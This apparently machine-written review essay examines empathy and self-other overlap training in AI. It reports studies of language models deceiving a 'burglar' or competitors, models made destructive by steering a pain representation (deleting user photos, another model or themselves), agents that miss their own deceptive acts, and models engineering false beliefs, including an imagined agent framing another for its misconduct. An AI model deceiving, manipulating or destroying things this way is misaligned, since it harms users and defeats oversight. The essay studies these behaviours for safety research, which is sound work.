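Suppose Ben burns his hand on the coffee pot. Anna may share his state, wincing as if she had burned her own hand. She may understand it, knowing that he is in pain. And she may care about it, wanting his pain to stop for his sake. These often occur together, but they don't have to. A torturer understands pain without caring about it, and a calm nurse can care about a patient without sharing their pain.

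Sharing someone's pain can even get in the way of helping them. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, reviews research suggesting that another person's pain can overwhelm an observer, who then tries to relieve their own discomfort instead of the other person's. Anna could do this by looking away or leaving the room. Shared feeling can also lead to favouritism, so Anna might rush to help Ben but ignore a stranger who had burned a hand at the next table. Wyrick cites evidence that deliberately taking the other person's perspective makes people more impartial. If so, some of the moral benefit attributed to mirroring may come from mentalizing.

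Researchers also disagree about whether a machine would come to share feelings unless someone designed it to. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that a system which learns a general model of the world should represent an action or a feeling in much the same way regardless of whose it is, just as it recognises an object wherever the object appears. *niceness is unnatural* argues that human empathy depends on quirks of the human brain that an AI need not share.

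*Against empathy-by-default* disputes the view that empathy arises by default, and quotes a defender of that view who concedes that evolution has often reduced empathy so that it excludes rivals and members of other groups. Training that rewards a machine for beating its competitors might reduce its empathy in the same way.

In language models, representing an emotion is at least partly separate from responding to it. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) examined a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A probe could read the emotion in a person's message from the model's middle layers with up to 63.6% accuracy, but the model's replies only partly matched that emotion, and the match weakened most for negative emotions. The mismatch is not necessarily a fault, because a good reply to a frightened person should not sound frightened. But it makes a model's representation of a person's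 emotion a poor guide to how the model will treat that person.

A more troubling result comes from *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), which looked for a representation of pain in 25 language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers averaged each model's internal numbers over sentences about painful situations, such as injury, grief and humiliation, and subtracted the average for sentences about fear, anger, bad events and other things that people might confuse with pain. The difference is a direction, a pattern that researchers can detect in the model's internal numbers or add to them.

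The pain direction responded when someone in a conversation harmed the model, but not when the model observed a user's suffering. The directions for fear and negative emotion did the opposite. So, at least for this representation, the models did not treat the user's pain like their own.

Making the pain direction respond to users as well might not fix this. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the direction to Qwen models, or trained the models to similar effect, the models became more destructive. They pressed buttons that deleted the user's photos, another model or themselves in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without the change, even when doing so brought no benefit. When one model had to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. Its accuracy on factual questions stayed the same, so the change had not simply broken it.

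Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pain direction mostly disrupts harm avoidance, and that the models were not mainly trying to escape an unpleasant state. The experiment does not show whether language models feel pain, or what would happen if a user's suffering activated the direction naturally. But it gives designers a reason to be careful, because a machine that took on its users' pain might become less considerate.

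### Training a model to represent others as itself

Carauleanu and colleagues tried to build in a different kind of sharing. Their method, self-other overlap training, makes a language model process sentences about someone else more as it processes sentences about itself:

1. The model reads a prompt about itself. In one, it is planning to steal an item and has to point out one room to itself. A program records the model's internal numbers at one layer.
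2. The model reads the same prompt with "Bob" in place of "you", and the program records the numbers again.
3. The program calculates the loss, a measure of how far apart the two lists are.
4. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, and the process repeats with other items and wordings.

The loss is the average squared difference between the two lists:

loss = (1/n) × Σᵢ (selfᵢ − otherᵢ)²

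If the lists were two numbers long, say (0.2, 0.9) for the model and (0.6, 0.1) for Bob, the loss would be (0.16 + 0.64) / 2, or 0.40. If training changed Bob's list to (0.3, 0.7), the loss would fall to 0.025.

The method doesn't specify which room the model should name. It is appealing because it changes how the model processes the situation, whereas a model rewarded for honest answers might learn only to sound honest. But the loss doesn't require the model to treat Bob as well as it treats itself. It would be just as low if the model came to mislead itself the way it misleads Bob.

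To test the method, Carauleanu and colleagues told each model that it was in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room held a cheap object and another an expensive one, and only the model knew which was where. Both the model and Bob wanted to steal the expensive object. Bob asked where it was, and the model had to recommend a room. Naming the room with the cheap object counted as deception.

They then tested the models in two less similar situations. In "Treasure Hunt", the model could mislead a competitor about where the treasure was, and in "Escape Room" about where to find a key. Before training, all three models deceived in at least 98% of cases in both situations. A final test, "Perspectives", checked whether the models could still tell their own view from Bob's. The model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and the model had to say where Bob thought it was.

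| Model | Deceptive in the burglar task, before and after | Deceptive in Treasure Hunt, after | Deceptive in Escape Room, after | Correct about Bob's belief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 73.6% → 17.2% | 99.7% | 59.2% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 100% → 9.3% | 0% | 6.6% | 100% |
| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100% → 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% | 95.2% |

Asking the models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect. The training barely reduced the models' general ability. On a standard test of conversation, Mistral's score hardly changed, and the larger models' scores fell by less than half a point from almost 9.

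These figures come from the longer of two versions of the paper. In the workshop version, Carauleanu and colleagues tested only Mistral, and its deception rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9%. They used a loss that compared the model's next-word probabilities instead of its internal numbers. Training with this loss is closer to directly training the model to give Bob the answer it would give itself, although its internal numbers for the two kinds of prompt also became more alike.

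Mistral's results on the less similar tasks also changed between versions of the paper. In the workshop version, deception fell to 57.8% in Treasure Hunt but only to 94.6% in Escape Room, roughly the reverse of the results in the table. This makes it hard to predict which tasks the small model's training will carry over to. The larger models did much better, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication with any of them.

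### Less deception, or less attention to the other person?

The Perspectives test is the best evidence that the training did not merely stop the models from telling themselves apart from Bob. But the test was easy, and all three models had passed it every time before training. A model could answer a direct question about Bob's belief yet fail to use that belief when deciding what to tell him. Earlier research on functional theory of mind has found this failure in other models.

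The burglar task also cannot separate honesty from simpler habits. The honest answer is always the room with the expensive object, which is also the room the model would choose for itself. A trained model might have learned to be honest with Bob, to give Bob the answer it would choose for itself, or to name the room with the expensive object. Researchers could separate honesty from the other two by changing what Bob wants. If he asked for the cheap object, an honest model would send him to it, while a model with either other habit would send him to the expensive one.

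The distinction matters outside the laboratory because people and machines need different things, so a considerate robot has to know how a person differs from it. If Ben asked for something to keep him going, a robot waiter that treated him exactly like itself might bring him a charging cable. Because it has no allergies, it could also recommend the walnut cake without checking whether he can eat nuts.

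The loss is supposed to reduce deception by making the two representations overlap, but the evidence for this link is mixed. In Gemma, deception fell from 100% to 9.3%, although overlap did not change in the first type of layer measured. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured another type of layer and found that overlap had increased there. They may have been right to check, but the second measure is weaker evidence because they chose it after seeing the results.

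Carauleanu and colleagues' second experiment used two simple agents that moved around a flat space containing a goal and a trap. Only the blue agent had information about which was which, so the red agent tended to follow it. The researchers first trained the blue agent to lure the red one into the trap before going to the goal. After overlap training, the blue agent behaved much like one that had never had an incentive to deceive, even though it still earned rewards for deception. With 500 or more episodes of behaviour, the researchers could also distinguish deceptive agents from honest ones every time, because the deceptive agents had lower overlap.

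This result is weaker support than it looks because of what "self" and "other" meant here. The program recorded the blue agent's internal numbers when the red agent was out of sight, and again with the red agent inserted into the scene. Making the two records alike teaches the blue agent to respond less to the red agent's presence. An agent that hardly responds to its companion will neither lure it into a trap nor warn it about one. An honest agent that heads straight for the goal would also have high overlap on this measure, because it has little reason to react to anyone following it.

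For the language models, a request for honesty is a weak baseline. A better comparison would be ordinary training on honest answers, or a method that changes the model's internal numbers without merging self and other. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) describes one such method, which finds a direction that distinguishes honest runs from deceptive ones and adds it to runs that a detector expects to be deceptive. Of 216 deceptive runs, 121 (56%) became honest, but 13 of the 48 originally honest runs stopped being honest. Because the tasks differ from the burglar task, these rates do not show which method is better, but they do show that deception can be reduced from inside a model without self-other overlap.

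*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that to show that a model deceives on its own initiative, researchers must establish that misleading the listener is part of why the model prefers its answer, and that the aim is the model's own. In the burglar task, the aim came from the prompt, which told the model to want the object and to keep others from stealing it. The training may therefore have made the models worse at playing a thief without making them unwilling to deceive users.

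In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) object more generally that self-other overlap is "primarily intuition-driven" and depends on correctly identifying where a model represents itself and others. A prompt about "you" and a matching prompt about "Bob" also differ in grammar and in how familiar the names are, so some of the gap that training closes may reflect those differences instead. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest training on many rephrasings and translations to reduce this problem.

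They also warn that self-deception could undermine the method. If a model believed its own falsehood, treating Bob like itself would mean telling him the same falsehood. *Evolving Deception* (2026) gives some support to this concern. According to a separate auditing program, agents refined to deceive recognised only about 70% of their own deceptive acts, while agents in the ordinary and honesty-focused conditions recognised all of theirs.

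Even a large and lasting fall in deception would not make a model considerate. In the burglar task, the honest model helps a thief. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) reports that strengthening antisocial features inside a language model made it more exploitative and aggressive but no more deceptive. It was no more willing, for instance, to hide a car's defect from a buyer. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), however, found that models told more lies after being trained to express narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism. Since lying and exploitation can change separately, researchers need to measure both.

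### Artificial empathy that stops at understanding

Kuhn and colleagues propose a way to build considerate machines that starts from simulation theory. A machine watching an unfamiliar scene first has to work out which things in it are agents. Their program tries to predict what it sees by assuming that something in the scene acts roughly as the program itself would if it had different goals. If the predictions are accurate, the program has found an agent and learned something about what that agent wants.

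They tested this in a 15-by-15 gridworld. The program started from a network that had learned to collect food. It then watched another agent whose goal was to reach the lower-left edge, while a decoy moved at random. After 35 episodes, the program's imitation of the purposeful agent was far better than random movement and almost as good as the agent's own behavior. To imitate the agent, the program had to ignore the decoy and revise its own food-seeking values. The test was small, with one real agent and one decoy, and the program was built much like the agent it watched.

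Kuhn and colleagues hope eventually to combine the machine's goals with those of the agents around it, which they think would give it a tendency to care. They have not built that part, which would determine how the machine treats others. The program they tested learns what another agent is trying to do, which both a helper and a rival need to know. To make the machine considerate, its designers would have to choose how much weight to give the other agent's goals, and learning those goals more accurately doesn't settle that choice.

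### Frog, Toad and the distress they share

Carauleanu and colleagues trained their models to have overlap. Wyrick asked whether it would arise without such training, and whether it would lead to help. The experiment used a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, move through a landscape together. Rough ground drains their energy, and a character that runs out is stuck until it catches a fly or the other character gives it energy. The landscape moves forward only if both characters do, so each has a selfish reason to help the other.

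Wyrick trained small neural networks to play as Frog. On each turn, the network chose to hop, jump for a fly, leap five spaces or help Toad. It learned from about six million game situations, each labelled with the approximately best action. Wyrick tried 50 combinations of settings and saved over 3,500 snapshots of the networks during training.

To find mirror-like units, Wyrick measured how much each unit's average activity rose when Frog was in distress, and how much it rose when Toad was. A unit's score is the smaller of the two rises, so a unit scores well only if it responds to both characters' distress. For example, one unit's activity was 0.003 when neither was in distress, 0.054 when Frog was and 0.039 when Toad was. The rises are 0.051 and 0.036, so it scores 0.036. Wyrick averaged the scores to give each snapshot a single index.

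In a network that Wyrick examined closely, four units in the first layer responded to both characters' distress. Wyrick traced the strongest connections from these and other units, and found three routes to an action:

| Units feeding the route | Action it favoured |
|---|---|
| Almost entirely the mirror-like units | Leap, which Wyrick interprets as Frog saving itself |
| Only units that responded differently to Frog and Toad | Help |
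| Both kinds | Help |

The route that depended most on mirroring thus led to self-protection. Wyrick suggests this happens because the mirror-like units do not mark whose distress it is, so Frog acts as though it might be in trouble itself. This resembles Anna leaving the room when Ben scalds his hand. Both routes to helping used units that distinguished Toad from Frog, which fits the evidence that people help better when they don't confuse another person's distress with their own.

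Wyrick calls the route that used both kinds of unit a basis for empathy, but the experiment cannot show that mirroring gave the networks a motive to help. They helped because the training labels marked helping as the right answer in certain situations, and they didn't choose between their own interests and Toad's.

The study also can't show that the mirror-like units contributed to Frog's helping. Wyrick inferred the routes from connection strengths and average activity, and reports no test that switched off or changed the units. Such a test would be easy in a network this small. If the mirror-like units matter for helping, silencing them should make Frog help Toad less often.

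Those units may have responded to both characters for a simpler reason. The game represents each character as a number that depends on what it is doing. A hopping Frog is 4, a hopping Toad is 5, and either one in distress is 9. A unit that only added the two numbers would become more active whenever either character was in distress. The table compares these sums with the activity of two of Wyrick's four units, assuming that a character not in distress is hopping.

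| In distress | Sum of the two numbers | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Toad | 4 + 9 = 13 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| Frog | 9 + 5 = 14 | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| Both | 9 + 9 = 18 | 0.101 | 0.129 |

The other two units rank the situations in the same order. This suggests, but does not prove, that the units were only adding. Wyrick could check by giving distress a code no larger than the others, or a different code for each character. If the mirror-like responses then disappeared, they would have come from the numbering.

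The index of mirror-like activity peaked early in training, soon after the network had become fairly good at the game, then fell steadily while the network continued to improve. Wyrick takes the peak as a sign that shared representations matter most when a network has to be flexible. The network may instead have learned first to detect that somebody was in trouble and then to tell who it was, a distinction it needed to choose between jumping for a fly and helping. If so, a designer who wanted a helpful network would have little reason to preserve the early pattern.

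### Understanding others can also serve to influence them

Mentalizing has the opposite problem. An agent that tracks how Ben's view differs from its own can use that knowledge to help him or to mislead him. If a robot waiter knows that Ben wrongly thinks his cup is full, it can warn him or keep quiet until he has paid for the coffee. Wimmer and Perner found that the abilities to help and to mislead also appear together in children.

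*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, the June 2026 experiment in which GPT-5 outscored people at creating false beliefs, tested this use of mentalizing. In each of 600 tasks, the player had to make certain characters hold certain beliefs without talking them into anything. The player could send characters in and out of rooms and move or alter objects. For example, to make Ben falsely believe that his cup was full, a player could let him see it full, send him out and then empty it. Harder tasks involved several beliefs at once, or beliefs about what another character believed.

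The researchers tested six models and 40 people, who did a version of the tasks with objects they could drag across a screen. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform people. But its success depended more on the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding, than people's did. GPT-5 also did about as well at bringing about false beliefs as at answering questions about them, while the other recent models did worse at acting than at answering.

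The models and the people all succeeded more often at creating true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. The researchers call this a positive sign for AI safety, but it is only mildly reassuring because creating a false belief is harder. The player must control what a character fails to see as well as what the character sees. People show the same gap and still deceive one another. The researchers also chose the goals, so the results show what the models can do when told to, but not what they would choose to do.

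Unlike real people, the characters in these tasks stayed where the player put them and never became suspicious. But an assistant that decides which messages, search results or documents someone sees has similar control. The researchers describe an assistant that draws its user's attention to flight data so that the user correctly expects a friend to arrive late. They also imagine an agent that frames another for its own misconduct by making misleading evidence easy to find and suppressing the rest. Both agents would need to predict what a person will conclude from the information that person sees.

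Making a model worse at tracking people's beliefs would therefore limit its ability to manipulate them, but it would also stop it from detecting when they are mistaken. Self-other overlap training needs to avoid this second effect. Researchers could test whether it does by pairing the trained models with users who are wrong about something important and checking whether the models still detect and correct the mistake.
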